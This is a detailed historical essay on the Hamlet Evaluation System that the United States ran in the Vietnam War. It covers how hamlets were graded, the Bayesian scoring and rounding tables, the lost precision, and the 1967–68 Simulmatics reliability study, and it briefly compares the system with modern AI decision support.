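# The Hamlet Evaluation System of the Vietnam War and its lessons for algorithmic decisions in war

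## The war, the hamlets and the demand for a score

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) was a computerized reporting system that the United States ran in South Vietnam from 1967 to 1973. Each month American officers reported on the hamlets in their districts, more than 11,000 in all, and each hamlet received a grade from A (most secure) to E (least secure). A hamlet was a cluster of rural homes. Several hamlets made up a village, and several villages made up a district. Officials in Washington and in Saigon, the southern capital, wanted the grades to show whether pacification was working. Pacification was the effort to bring the rural population under the security and administration of the South Vietnamese government. From 1970 planners also used a version of the score to choose where to bomb.

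### A war inside the villages

The war grew out of a partition that was meant to be temporary. The Geneva Accords of 1954, which followed the defeat of the French, split Vietnam at the 17th parallel and promised elections two years later to reunite it. Young (2017) writes in *Computing War Narratives* that Ngo Dinh Diem, the American-backed leader of the South, pulled out of the vote because the northern leader, Ho Chi Minh, would have won. Diem also went after the communists who had stayed in the South. His government had arrested an estimated 65,000 people by the end of 1957, according to Prados in *The Conundrum of Pacification*. In 1959 the northern government in Hanoi let the survivors take up arms, and at the end of 1960 they formed the National Liberation Front, which its enemies called the Viet Cong.

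The Viet Cong fought as guerrillas, but they also governed. Prados describes the "parallel hierarchies" they built in the villages: farmers' and women's groups, health cooperatives, and offices that did the same jobs as the Saigon government's own. Saigon regarded villagers who joined one as compromised. The Viet Cong also didn't stand out from their neighbors. *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam* (Cooper, Corson and colleagues, 1972), a study for the Defense Department, notes that they came from the main body of southern Vietnamese, whereas the communist rebels whom the British fought in Malaya came almost entirely from the Chinese minority.

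*CIA and Rural Pacification* (2009), the agency's official history by Thomas Ahern, describes a hamlet in Quang Nam province whose friendliness would have misled a visitor. It lay a few hundred yards from a US Marine battalion's camp, and its residents sold the Marines most of their fruit and vegetables. A search in 1966 or 1967 found booby traps, concrete-lined bunkers, and Viet Cong documents inside a bamboo roof pole and under a hearth.

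Pacification was the answer to this second, political half of the war. It included village militias, teams of government workers who moved into hamlets, schemes to encourage defection, and for a time the forced resettlement of farmers. Americans never agreed on whether the word meant control of the population or its allegiance, or whether it referred to a short military operation or years of economic and political development. Prados notes that the Defense Department's dictionary of military terms still had no entry for it in 1974. Anyone measuring pacification would first have to decide, at least implicitly, which of these meanings to use.

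For some years the question was not very urgent. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 8*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes officials in 1964 and 1965 paying lip service to "hearts and minds" without programs to match. President Lyndon Johnson then took up what he called the "other war", and three conferences with South Vietnam's leaders, at Honolulu and Manila in 1966 and on Guam in March 1967, made pacification a higher priority. Meanwhile, the number of American troops in the country had grown from 23,300 at the end of 1964 to 385,300 two years later, and officials in Washington wanted to know what the troops were achieving.

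### Counting without a front line

Armies had usually been able to measure their progress on a map. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, begins with the Normandy landings of 1944, where commanders could track the capture of the beaches, the towns and the port of Cherbourg, and could count hedgerows even when the advance stalled. Holding ground in Vietnam was much weaker evidence of progress, because the enemy had no front line to push back and much of its strength lay in village politics.

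Most of what the Americans could easily count was their own side's activity. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in the Cambridge history of the war, gives an example from 1964. American advisers judged South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month, so the patrols concentrated on crowded fishing waters, where they could search many boats quickly, and neglected waters where they were more likely to find the Viet Cong.

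The most notorious figure was the body count, the tally of enemy dead that troops reported after a fight. In 1966 the United States settled on a strategy of attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. Analysts called the point when losses overtook replacements the "crossover point" and used the body count to look for it. The American headquarters in Saigon, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), added 28 losses for every 100 known dead, and 35 by 1967, to allow for wounded men who would die later or never fight again. These estimates depended on reports from officers who hurt their chances of promotion if they reported low numbers. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later the American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, remembered callers on the radio telling him to make up a figure when he had none.

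The total body count may not have been too high, despite the false counts. Bombing, shelling and disease killed many communist soldiers whose bodies no American saw, and *The War in Numbers* argues that these deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. Relevance was a worse problem than accuracy, since a village could lose ten guerrillas and still pay taxes to the Viet Cong. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a short history of how the US military assesses its operations, argues that even an accurate body count would have been the wrong measure of a war against insurgents.

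The generals' reliance on the count is also easy to exaggerate. Daddis wrote his study partly to correct the belief that the army measured nothing else. According to War on the Rocks, a defense website, MACV's headquarters used a variety of other measures, and the greatest inaccuracies were among units in the field.

The obvious alternative was to ask people on the spot. Washington already received a monthly tally of hamlets and population. In November 1966 the Pentagon's own analysts sorted them in tables under headings such as "undergoing clearing" and "VC control" (OASD/Systems Analysis, 1966). Prados writes that these classifications rested on little more than the opinions of South Vietnamese officials, which American advisers then reviewed. Such judgments could be badly wrong. In the spring of 1964 MACV certified some hamlets in Long An province as complete "strategic hamlets", the fortified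 settlements of an earlier program. George Allen, a CIA officer, recalled using U-2 spy plane photographs to show that they were Viet Cong combat hamlets.

A second case comes from Long An, in the same weeks that Washington was preparing the HES. In *The Day Loc Tien Was Pacified*, the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg describes the morning of 9 December 1966, when officials formally declared three neighboring hamlets "pacified". An American adviser told Ellsberg that government teams had rushed through other hamlets proposed for the same status, mainly taking a census. One of these was contested and another was under Viet Cong control, and the adviser refused to certify either. Ellsberg believed that officials held a ceremony for the contested hamlet anyway.

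Longer written reports did not solve the problem. A reader in Saigon had no sound way to add up pages of prose from 44 provinces, or to compare one month's reports with the last when different officers had written them. Belcher, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, gives another reason for distrust. A RAND study of the advisers in 1964 had found many of them contemptuous of the Vietnamese they worked with, and a standard form with numbers offered a way to keep some of that prejudice out. But an adviser who spoke no Vietnamese still had to get the answers for the form from the same local officials.

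### McNamara's request

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had worked on statistical control for the Army Air Forces in the Second World War and then spent fifteen years at the Ford Motor Company, rising to president. At the Pentagon he promoted systems analysis, a method of judging, with numbers wherever possible, whether a weapon or program suits its purpose and how it fits with the others. Many accounts treat the war's statistics as his doing. *The War in Numbers* suggests that the military might have counted nearly as much without him, and notes that its briefings stayed heavily statistical long after he left. McNamara did not always welcome the results. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau argued that the war was going badly, using the kind of figures he trusted. He was furious and asked the Secretary of State to see that it did not happen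 again.

Three years later, McNamara was harder to satisfy. In October 1966 he visited Vietnam, publicly criticized the pace of pacification, and asked Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, for criteria to measure its effect. *CIA and Rural Pacification* suggests that he passed over his own intelligence staff because he remembered how credulous the military had been in its reporting under Diem.

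McNamara had in mind a paper matrix that the Marines had devised in 1965 for scoring villages. The Marines fought in the northernmost provinces and took a strong interest in village security. Their Pacific commander, General Victor Krulak, held that "the real war is among the people", as *The Combined Action Program* quotes him. Their matrix covered the Viet Cong's military and political organization, as well as intangibles such as villagers' attitudes to the government and the effect of American aid. A village could score up to 100 percent, and a score of 80 or more earned the top rating. According to Belcher, McNamara wanted the same kind of scoring in more detail, hamlet by hamlet, which business computers had now made practical.

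John Hart, the CIA station chief in Saigon, had reservations about the original. He called the Marines' graphs and charts "handsome" but thought the Marines' gains depended too heavily on Americans staying in the hamlets. His station judged that, as of August 1966, none of those hamlets was secure enough for the Marines to leave. A score that rises while foreign troops guard a hamlet may measure only the protection those troops provide.

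McNamara ordered the new scheme on a Monday. CIA officers drafted the criteria on Wednesday in a single session that ran late into the evening, the agency cleared them on Thursday, and McNamara approved them on the spot on Friday. John O'Reilly, recently back from a province in the Mekong Delta, had pressed for simplicity so that officers in the field would not be overloaded with paperwork. The checklist had eighteen indicators in six groups of three, with each indicator rated on five levels. It covered Viet Cong military strength and subversion, the hamlet's defenses, its government, and its social and economic life. One telling sign was whether local officials dared to spend the night in the hamlet. The drafters deliberately left out counts of enemy dead, yards of barbed wire and young fish given to farmers. They believed that their grid made it "virtually impossible for the rating officer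 to fudge", but advisers and historians have disputed this ever since.

Belcher instead credits the design to private contractors whom the CIA and the Pentagon's research agency sent to Saigon. The two accounts are compatible if CIA officers wrote the criteria and contractors built the data system around them. Allen flew to Saigon to test the scheme. He found some unhappiness at MACV, which had commissioned its own study, but the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, liked the format and ordered its use nationwide from 1 January 1967.

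In May 1967 Johnson's administration brought the civilian and military sides of pacification together in a new joint agency, Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support (CORDS), under the American commander, General William Westmoreland. Its first head was Robert Komer, who had been in charge of the "other war" for Johnson at the White House. Komer had argued that pacification would win few people over until it could use military resources.

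CORDS collected the HES data through its district advisers, the American officers who, with Vietnamese counterparts, reported on the hamlets of one district each. Belcher calls the advisers "embodied sensors". Electronic devices could detect movement along a supply trail, but not whether a farmer trusted the village chief. That information had to come from what a young officer heard, usually through a translator.

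### What the letters meant

*The War in Numbers* describes a scale of letter grades that combined who controlled a hamlet with how well its people lived. In an A hamlet, the government had almost eliminated the Viet Cong and was providing schooling, health care and economic opportunity. In B and C hamlets, government control was reasonably secure, though there was perhaps some Viet Cong presence and services were weaker. In a D hamlet, the Viet Cong had a significant political and military presence at night. In an E hamlet, they dominated after dark, and government programs achieved little even in daylight. The reports listed hamlets under outright Viet Cong control, the category below E, as "VC".

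| Month | A | B | C | D | E | VC | Share graded A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 156 | 1,522 | 3,022 | 2,347 | 903 | 3,880 | 40% |
| January 1968 | 239 | 1,764 | 3,328 | 2,239 | 438 | 3,838 | 45% |
| May 1968 | 179 | 1,361 | 3,139 | 2,416 | 466 | 4,002 | 40% |
| January 1969 | 265 | 2,331 | 4,255 | 1,396 | 250 | 2,850 | 60% |
| January 1970 | 440 | 5,613 | 3,121 | 1,471 | 96 | 599 | 81% |

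The dip in 1968 follows the Tet Offensive, the attacks that communist forces launched across South Vietnam at the end of January. The communist forces took over a good deal of countryside but suffered very heavy losses, and pacification more than recovered the ground in the second half of the year. The government then spread itself "fast and thin", choosing superficial control of many hamlets over firm control of fewer. That helps explain why B grades multiplied while A grades stayed rare.

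Changes in measurement may account for some of the rise. Data from a revised HES, in which a computer derived the grade from advisers' answers to factual questions, begin in July 1969. Planners used its score from 1970, so the last row of the table may not be on quite the same scale as the others. The table also leaves out hamlets without a grade, of which there were more than 1,600 in January 1969.

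Officials preferred to quote shares of the population, which looked better. In January 1967, 40 percent of hamlets were graded A to C, but they held about 55 percent of the people the system covered. Part of the gap came from people fleeing Viet Cong areas, mainly to escape American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling. Their flight raised the government's share of the population without making any hamlet more secure.

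American troop numbers peaked at 543,000 in April 1969, fell to 24,200 by the end of 1972, and dropped to almost zero with the withdrawal of 1973. American use of the HES also ended in 1973, although the *User Note* accompanying the HES files in the US National Archives dates the last of them to 1974.

The HES now comes up in arguments about AI decision support systems, which use AI to sort data, identify or rank possible targets, or suggest actions to a human who decides. Belcher calls it a precursor of "big data" analytics. In both cases, a commander receives a short output in place of many uncertain observations and may use force based on it. However, people wrote the HES's rules in advance and the computer applied them, without learning from the data.

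## How 169 answers became one letter: the program records

In the original HES, the district adviser graded each hamlet on the eighteen indicators, and a machine averaged the results into a letter grade. In the revised HES, a computer did the grading. Both procedures discarded much of what the adviser had reported. A planner reading the revised printouts could not tell whether a hamlet had earned its letter barely or easily.

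### Eighteen letters and an average

According to Belcher, Dorothy Clark and Charles Wyman of the Research Analysis Corporation, a contractor, worked with George Allen of the CIA to turn the agency's checklist into a computer system. They designed and programmed it in about two weeks, to be ready for the start in January 1967.

The team gave every hamlet a code number and a map coordinate, and gave every adviser a worksheet and a guide to what each letter meant on each indicator. On the indicator for economic improvement programs, an E hamlet had no programs. A C hamlet had basic programs under way and residents who took an interest in them. In an A hamlet, most programs were well advanced, they met a popular demand, and residents kept taking part. This scale combined the state of the programs with the residents' attitude toward them, so an adviser who found a well-run program that nobody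 liked had to decide which mattered more.

The machine then averaged the eighteen letters. Averaging lets a strength in one field cancel a weakness in another. If an A counts 5 and an E counts 1, a hamlet with nine As and nine Cs has the same average as a hamlet with eighteen Bs. The nine Cs could be all the indicators on the Viet Cong and the hamlet's defenses, and the nine As all those on administration, welfare and the economy.

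Besides giving letter grades, the adviser estimated how confident he was in the report and could use boxes on the back of the worksheet to describe corruption, tax collection, the roads and how villagers received American troops. The province adviser gathered the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where staff put the data for each hamlet on a single 80-column punched card. That made 11,355 cards a month for a Univac 1005, a punched-card machine that often broke down. Cards went missing, and Saigon did not get magnetic tape storage until 1968.

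The most striking output was a map. Until then, Vietnamese cartographers had traced a new map of government and Viet Cong control by hand each month, marking whole districts or provinces. A "contested" district on such a map could mislead a newcomer about how much of its population the government influenced. The Defense Department paid Howard Fisher of Harvard $40,000 to adapt his mapping program, SYMAP. The adapted program divided South Vietnam into one-kilometer squares and printed each hamlet's letter in its square. Commanders could now see differences within a district, but they could not tell from the map which letters the advisers had doubted, because a confident B and a guessed B looked the same.

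### From ledger card to printout

The manuals for the revised HES are in a National Archives collection of program documents, *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) Basic Master File, 1969*. The command manual, dated September 1971, criticizes the original ratings as "both subjective and multi-dimensional", a criticism that fits the scale for economic programs well. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) traces the change to two 1968 studies, which showed that the advisers' letters did not always match conditions in the hamlets. The United States then hired a defense consulting firm to develop a more objective measure.

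Belcher quotes a 1972 assessment by Cooper and colleagues that the HES had needed very few major revisions. That is a fair description of the framework, which kept the monthly reports, the district advisers and the five letter grades. But the rating method was new, and advisers could no longer grade hamlets themselves.

An adviser now picked numbered answers to questions such as whether government authorities enforced the law in the hamlet after dark. An 8 meant that the question did not apply, and a 9 meant that the adviser did not know. Dell and Querubin count 169 questions. The command manual gives totals of 139 for 1970 and 165 from January 1971. The designers had built the files so that they could add and drop questions, which may explain the different totals.

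| Questions from January 1971 | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|
| About the hamlet | 21 | 59 |
| About the village | 4 | 81 |

For 1971 the program added 29 unscored questions about particular government programs, so at most 136 of the 165 questions could affect a hamlet's grade. More than half of the 165 concerned the village, so hamlets in the same village shared many of their answers. Land tenure, for example, appears only in the village questions.

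The adviser collected answers between about the 3rd and the 23rd of each month and noted them on ledger cards. He was supposed to visit the hamlets with the South Vietnamese district chief. Where he could not, he relied on village chiefs, government workers, defectors and other Americans in the area. Near the end of the month a computer-printed form arrived from Saigon, and he copied his answers onto it. The form was due at the province adviser's office by the 2nd of the next month, at regional headquarters by the 4th and in Saigon by the 5th. The province adviser could comment on how reliable a district's reports were, but he could not change an answer.

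Analysts in Saigon then checked the forms, which took about 12 person-days for a monthly batch and 15 for a quarterly one. With more than 11,000 hamlets in a monthly batch, each analyst checked over 900 a day. At that speed they could catch blank or illegible entries but were unlikely to catch false ones. Operators punched the answers onto cards, and an IBM System/360 Model 50 running more than fifty programs updated the files, computed the ratings and printed the reports. The first reports were ready by about the 15th.

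The quarterly pages came with the previous quarter's answers already printed on them, and the adviser crossed out only those that had changed. This saved a great deal of copying, but an answer nobody had reconsidered for a year looked the same in the file as one the adviser had just confirmed. That was a real danger if advisers worked as hastily as one of them later recalled. The program's "data discrepancy report" was a partial safeguard. It listed answers that seemed to contradict each other so that the adviser could correct them, but it would miss an outdated answer that was consistent with the others.

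### From answers to a submodel score

The computer sorted the scored questions into 19 submodels, each on one subject, such as enemy military activity, law enforcement, public health or land tenure. Within each submodel, it assumed the hamlet belonged to one of five hidden classes, from A to E, and used the answers to calculate the probability of each class.

It did this with Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. As Dell and Querubin explain, the calculation began with a flat prior, so each class had a probability of 0.2 before the computer read any answers. For every possible answer, the computer also stored five conditional probabilities, which were the probabilities of getting that answer about an A hamlet, a B hamlet, and so on down to E. The full table of these probabilities for one question is its conditional probability matrix.

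For each answer, the computer multiplied the current probability of every class by the stored number for that class. It then rescaled the five products so that they added up to 1. The result, called the posterior, was the starting point for the next answer. After *n* answers, the probability of a class *c* was:

P(*c* | answers) = 0.2 × P(answer 1 | *c*) × … × P(answer *n* | *c*) ÷ S

Here S is the sum of the same product over all five classes. The computer then gave 5 points to class A, 4 to B, 3 to C, 2 to D and 1 to E, and took the average of the points, weighted by the posterior. This average is the expected value:

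Submodel score = 5 × P(A) + 4 × P(B) + 3 × P(C) + 2 × P(D) + 1 × P(E)

An example with invented probabilities shows how quickly a score could move. Suppose an adviser reports no enemy attacks, and the probability of that answer is 0.6 for an A hamlet, 0.3 for a B, 0.1 for a C, and 0.05 each for a D and an E. (These numbers need not add up to 1, because they describe the same answer in five different kinds of hamlet.) Suppose also that a second, independent answer has the same five probabilities.

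| Invented example | A | B | C | D | E | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 3.00 |
| After one answer | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 4.23 |
| After two answers | 0.774 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 4.73 |

After one answer the score is 4.23, which rounds to 4, a B. After two it is 4.73, which rounds to 5, an A.

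Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the answers are independent, meaning that among hamlets of the same class, one answer gives no clue to the next. Many HES questions probably didn't meet this condition. The manual quotes one question on whether the authorities enforced the law by day and another on whether they did so at night, and the answers would tend to agree. If the second answer only repeats the first, the hamlet should score only 4.23, a B, but the computer would still give it 4.73, an A. Overlapping questions would therefore have made the result more certain than the evidence justified and pushed scores toward the ends of the scale.

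Taking the expected value also hid conflicts in the evidence. A hamlet with an even chance of being an A or an E scores 3, and so does a hamlet that is certainly a C. Someone deciding whether to send troops, or aircraft, might want to treat the two very differently.

### Where the probabilities came from

The whole calculation depended on the stored conditional probabilities, which nobody had measured. To measure them, analysts would have needed a set of hamlets whose true class they already knew, but the purpose of the HES was to determine a hamlet's class.

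The designers asked military officers instead. Dell and Querubin found the relevant memos in an uncataloged collection at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington. Field officers received a survey with the message "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". Each survey covered the conditional probabilities in one submodel. For example, an officer had to give a number for how often a marginal hamlet would show a particular pattern of enemy taxation.

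The replies varied widely. For each probability, the designers dropped any reply more than two standard deviations from the mean (the standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean) and averaged the rest. This works well if the officers were all estimating the same thing and their errors were random, but badly if they disagreed about what made a hamlet "marginal" or had served in very different provinces. In another invented case, half the officers answer 0.2 and half answer 0.8. The rule would drop nobody and store 0.5, although no officer gave that estimate.

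Several submodels could use the same question with different probabilities. This could be reasonable, because the hidden class in each submodel concerned only that submodel's subject, and a hamlet could be safe from attack but badly governed.

The surviving master file holds 666 records, one for each answer that a submodel used. Each record contains five conditional probabilities, for a total of 3,330. They made grading clearly more consistent than it had been under the original HES, since two hamlets with identical answers in the same month now received the same grade, whoever their advisers were. But the grade still depended on judgment. The officers who returned the survey had decided how much each fact was worth for the whole country, a decision that hundreds of advisers had each made separately under the original system.

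Dell and Querubin conclude from the memos that the details of the algorithm were arbitrary, but they also report that large changes in the score were strongly correlated with changes in the security situation. The two findings are compatible because rough probabilities may be good enough to separate an A hamlet from a D hamlet but still far too rough to justify scoring one hamlet 4.49 and another 4.50.

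### Rounding and the decision tables

The computer nevertheless treated that difference as decisive. Before combining the submodel scores, it rounded each one to the nearest whole number. The National Archives documents list the bands:

| Grade | Points | Range of the unrounded score | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.50 to 5.00 | Best |
| B | 4 | 3.50 to 4.49 | Good |
| C | 3 | 2.50 to 3.49 | Acceptable |
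| D | 2 | 1.50 to 2.49 | Marginal |
| E | 1 | 1.00 to 1.49 | Worst |

The computer then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until one number remained. For each combination it used a decision table, a fixed grid in which it found the row and column that matched the inputs and read off the output.

*Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) describes the sequence as it stood at the end of 1969. It began with 20 scores because the computer used one of the 19 submodel scores twice. Tables condensed 18 of these into six, which covered the enemy's and the government's military positions, their political positions, social conditions and the economy. Further tables combined those six with the remaining two, on the impact of military activity and on political mobilization, into military, political and socioeconomic scores.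 A last table combined these three into the security score. Every level used the same two-way and three-way tables.

The two-way table took the average of its two inputs and rounded down. Written out in full, that rule gives this grid:

| | 5 (A) | 4 (B) | 3 (C) | 2 (D) | 1 (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 (A)** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **4 (B)** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **3 (C)** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
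| **2 (D)** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **1 (E)** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Dell and Querubin illustrate the effect with a simplified system of two submodels. If a hamlet's unrounded scores are 4.7 and 4.49, they round to 5 and 4, and the table combines them into a 4. If the scores are 4.7 and 4.50, they round to 5 and 5, and the table combines them into a 5. A difference of 0.01 in one submodel's score changes the result by a whole grade.

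Rounding down at every level also biased the ratings toward lower scores. If four rounded scores of 5, 5, 5 and 4 are combined in pairs, the two 5s give 5, the 5 and the 4 give 4, and those two results give 4 again, although the mean of the four scores is 4.75. With seven 5s and one 4, three rounds of pairing still end at 4, so a single B among eight scores gives the hamlet a B instead of an A.

The grade could even depend on which subjects the designers had paired. Consider rounded scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3. If the table pairs the 5 with the 3 and the two 4s with each other, both pairs give 4 and the result is 4, a B. If it pairs the 5 with a 4 and the other 4 with the 3, the pairs give 4 and 3, and the result is 3, a C, even though the hamlet's condition is the same.

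The three-way table was asymmetric, so swapping the inputs could change the output. The designers could therefore give one subject more weight than another. According to the command manual, military considerations counted for more than political ones in the overall rating in 1970. Since the last step combined three scores, an asymmetric table is a natural way to produce that imbalance.

Anyone with the decision tables and the scores can check a grade by hand. That was one reason Jia and colleagues kept the hierarchy when they later redesigned the tables. But this check starts from scores that the computer had already rounded.

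### Missing answers and hamlets under Viet Cong control

With a flat prior and no answers, every class keeps a probability of 0.2 and the expected value is exactly 3, so a hamlet about which nobody knew anything would receive a C. The designers therefore added a code, N, for "not evaluated". The computer subtracted 0.2 from each of the five posterior probabilities, squared the differences and added them up. If the total was below about 0.03, the answers had barely changed the probabilities, and the submodel received an N.

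Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the posterior for classes A to E is 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The squared differences from 0.20 add up to 0.025, so the result is N. Without the test, the expected value would have been 3.5 and the hamlet would have received a B based on almost no information. At the higher levels, the decision tables determined when a missing score made the combined score missing too.

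The computer calculated no overall score for hamlets under Viet Cong control. It assigned a hamlet a V if the adviser gave either of two answers to the first monthly question about enemy activity. Hamlets rated V make up about 3 percent of the monthly observations in Dell and Querubin's data. The system's most serious judgment, that the government had lost a hamlet, thus depended on one answer from an adviser who may not have been able to visit. The code X marked abandoned hamlets.

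The computer also produced ratings for villages, districts, provinces and the whole country, weighting the scores by population so that a large hamlet counted more than a small one.

### The new hierarchy of 1971

In October 1970 the head of CORDS asked for a study of whether the ratings could be made more sensitive to political conditions, especially terrorism and the Viet Cong's political organization. By December his analysts had a new method of combining the scores. The South Vietnamese government agreed to it in January, and the first official reports to use it came out in February.

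The analysts kept the scoring of the submodels, including the conditional probabilities, but changed how the scores were grouped and weighted. They gave the military and political ratings equal weight. Within the political rating, the government's position had counted for more than the enemy's, and they made the two equal. They moved law enforcement from the military side to the political side, reasoning that the National Police mainly pursued criminals and Viet Cong political agents, not enemy troops. They also replaced the socioeconomic rating with a "community development" rating, which covered schools, health, welfare, economic activity, political programs and the government's political position.

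The names of the ratings changed too. In 1970 the manual's "security" rating was only the military part of the system, and the final result was the "pacification" rating. From 1971, "security" meant the military and political ratings combined, and the final result became the "HES rating". Dell and Querubin call the final result the "security score" in both periods.

According to the manual, community development could change the final rating only if its own rating was much higher or lower than the security rating. The ordinary two-way table does not work this way. It turns a security rating of 4 and a community development rating of 3 into a 3, although the two are only one grade apart, so the last step in 1971 must have followed some other rule.

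Because of the rearrangement, a hamlet whose adviser gave the same answers in December 1970 and January 1971 could receive two different letters. The change may well have made the ratings a better measure of pacification, since the Viet Cong's political organization was a large part of what pacification was meant to defeat. But anyone who saw a province's ratings rise or fall between those months would have had to work out how much was due to events in the province and how much to the new scoring.

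### The numbers that nobody kept

The unrounded submodel scores existed only in the mainframe's memory while the program ran. Dell and Querubin report that the computer never printed or saved them. The master file's layout had no space for them because each rating took up a single character.

The computer rounded the 19 submodel scores first and then combined only whole numbers, so there was never an unrounded security score. This makes it harder to say what it means for a hamlet to be close to a cut-off. A hamlet could be close because a single submodel score stood at 4.49, even if the other eighteen were far from any boundary. It could also have several scores just short of a boundary and still keep its grade if one of them crossed, because the tables might give the same result for either score.

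It is less clear how much of the remaining detail reached the people who planned operations. Dell and Querubin conclude from the coding manuals that, for individual hamlets, the program reported only the overall score. But the 1971 command manual in the National Archives describes an "Information Report" that gave computed ratings on several models for every hamlet and village, and lists it among the reports for general users. Analysts could also order a list of hamlets whose grades had changed, with the answers that had changed. The program may have circulated more detail in 1971 than in 1970, or planners may have worked from fewer reports than the manual offered. A planner with the Information Report could have seen, for example, that a hamlet graded B overall had an A for its defenses and a D for enemy political activity.

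Even that planner would have seen only letters. If three hamlets scored 3.50, 4.49 and 4.50 for enemy military activity, the printout would show the first two as Bs, although they were almost a full point apart. The third would get an A for scoring 0.01 more than the second. The planner could not have known which Bs were almost As, whether the answers behind a C agreed or conflicted, or how widely the surveyed officers had differed over the probabilities. The computer had already calculated the unrounded scores, and printing one decimal place beside each letter would have revealed the close cases.

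The data tapes would probably have been destroyed if a lawsuit over IBM had not put them under subpoena. Dell and Querubin took the advisers' answers from the tapes and the probabilities from the papers at Fort McNair, recalculated the scores, and reproduced every rounded score on the tapes. They could then see, more than forty years later, which hamlets had just missed a better grade, and they used those cases to study the bombing.

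## Reliability studies made during the war

In June 1967, about six months after the HES began, MACV decided that an outside organization should find out whether a different observer, looking at the same hamlet in the same month, would have given the same answers as the adviser. Recalculating the scores could not settle this, because it shows only what the computer did with the advisers' answers. The Army Concept Team in Vietnam, an evaluation unit, hired the Simulmatics Corporation of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and field work began in August. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) compared the advisers' ratings with three other ratings, which the researchers obtained from interviews in the hamlets.

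### A second opinion on 106 hamlets

The researchers visited 40 districts in 18 provinces, about 18 percent of the districts that had advisers. They picked districts that varied in terrain, security and government priority, so the sample was not representative of the country. Teams of one Special Forces officer and one civilian analyst questioned the advisers, usually staying overnight, and promised them anonymity. Meanwhile, students from Saigon University went into 106 hamlets in 28 of the districts and interviewed 543 residents and 66 hamlet officials. The two groups coordinated only in Saigon, so that residents would not connect them.

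The students asked about the harvest, the school, taxes and whether it was safe to go to the market in the evening, but they didn't ask anyone for a grade. The analysts then converted each interview into letter grades using the advisers' guidelines. If two residents' answers indicated a D on some indicator, one a C and two a B, the hamlet's citizen rating on that indicator was a C. The analysts based a second rating on the hamlet chief's interview. For the third, they used their own judgment to choose a grade between the lowest and highest from the interviews.

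Pool and colleagues recognized that their comparison could measure reliability, which is agreement between observers, but not validity, which is agreement with the truth. To test validity, they would have needed to know for certain how pacified a hamlet was, and nobody did. Observers could agree and still be wrong about a place like the Quang Nam hamlet that sold fruit to the Marines and hid bunkers from them. An adviser, a hamlet chief who feared the Viet Cong and a student from Saigon might all have called it friendly. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because the adviser may be the one who is right.

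### Agreement on security, much less on development

The main results were correlations, which run from −1 to +1. At 0, knowing one rating is no help in predicting the other.

| Adviser's rating compared with | All ratings | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet citizens | 0.07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

(The residents knew too little about some topics for the analysts to split their ratings into security and development.)

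Pool and colleagues called the security ratings highly reliable, which is generous for a correlation of 0.53. At that level, one rating accounts for about 28 percent of the variation in the other. But they had a good argument that the figure understates the advisers' accuracy, because the interview ratings also contained a lot of random error. If the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, the correlation between the ratings equals the product of their correlations with the truth. Two ratings that each correlate at 0.73 with the truth would therefore correlate at only 0.53 with each other. On the same assumptions, the analysts' figure for development implies that each rating correlates at about 0.37 with the truth.

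The sample also made agreement harder to reach. More than four-fifths of the hamlets were graded B or C, and observers would probably agree more often about hamlets at opposite ends of the scale. The students could not safely enter any hamlets graded E or listed as Viet Cong, so the study contained no direct evidence about the worst grades.

The errors in the ratings were probably related. Of the 40 advisers, 30 named the Vietnamese district chief as a source for their reports and 18 named village or hamlet chiefs. When an adviser agreed with a hamlet chief, he may sometimes have been agreeing with his own informant. The analysts relied partly on interviews with the same chiefs, so their 0.53 isn't independent confirmation either. The residents were least likely to have supplied the adviser's information, and their ratings had almost no relation to his. Advisers' and residents' ratings were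 within one letter of each other in 68.9 percent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 66.8 percent.

The figures for single topics varied even more:

| Topic | Citizens | Chiefs | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong military incidents | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Education | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Hamlet defense plan | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Medical services | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Economic improvement programs | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
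| Misconduct by friendly forces | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

Attacks, classrooms and pupils are probably at the top of the list because people can count them. The last row, on misconduct by American and South Vietnamese forces, is more troubling. Advisers reported misconduct in a separate part of the worksheet that did not affect the grade, and their reports had no relation to what Vietnamese in the hamlets told the students.

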